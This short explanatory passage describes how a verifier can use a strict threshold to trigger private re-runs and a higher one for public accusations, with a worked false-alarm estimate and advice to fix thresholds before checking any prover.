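The graded response lets a verifier use different thresholds for different actions. Exceeding a strict threshold can trigger a private re-run, which does little harm to an honest prover, while a public accusation requires much stronger evidence. With 1,000 checks a day and a 1% false alarm rate, the verifier would re-examine about ten honest runs a day. It should set both thresholds before the first check and apply them to every prover, so that it can't tighten them for one it already suspects.
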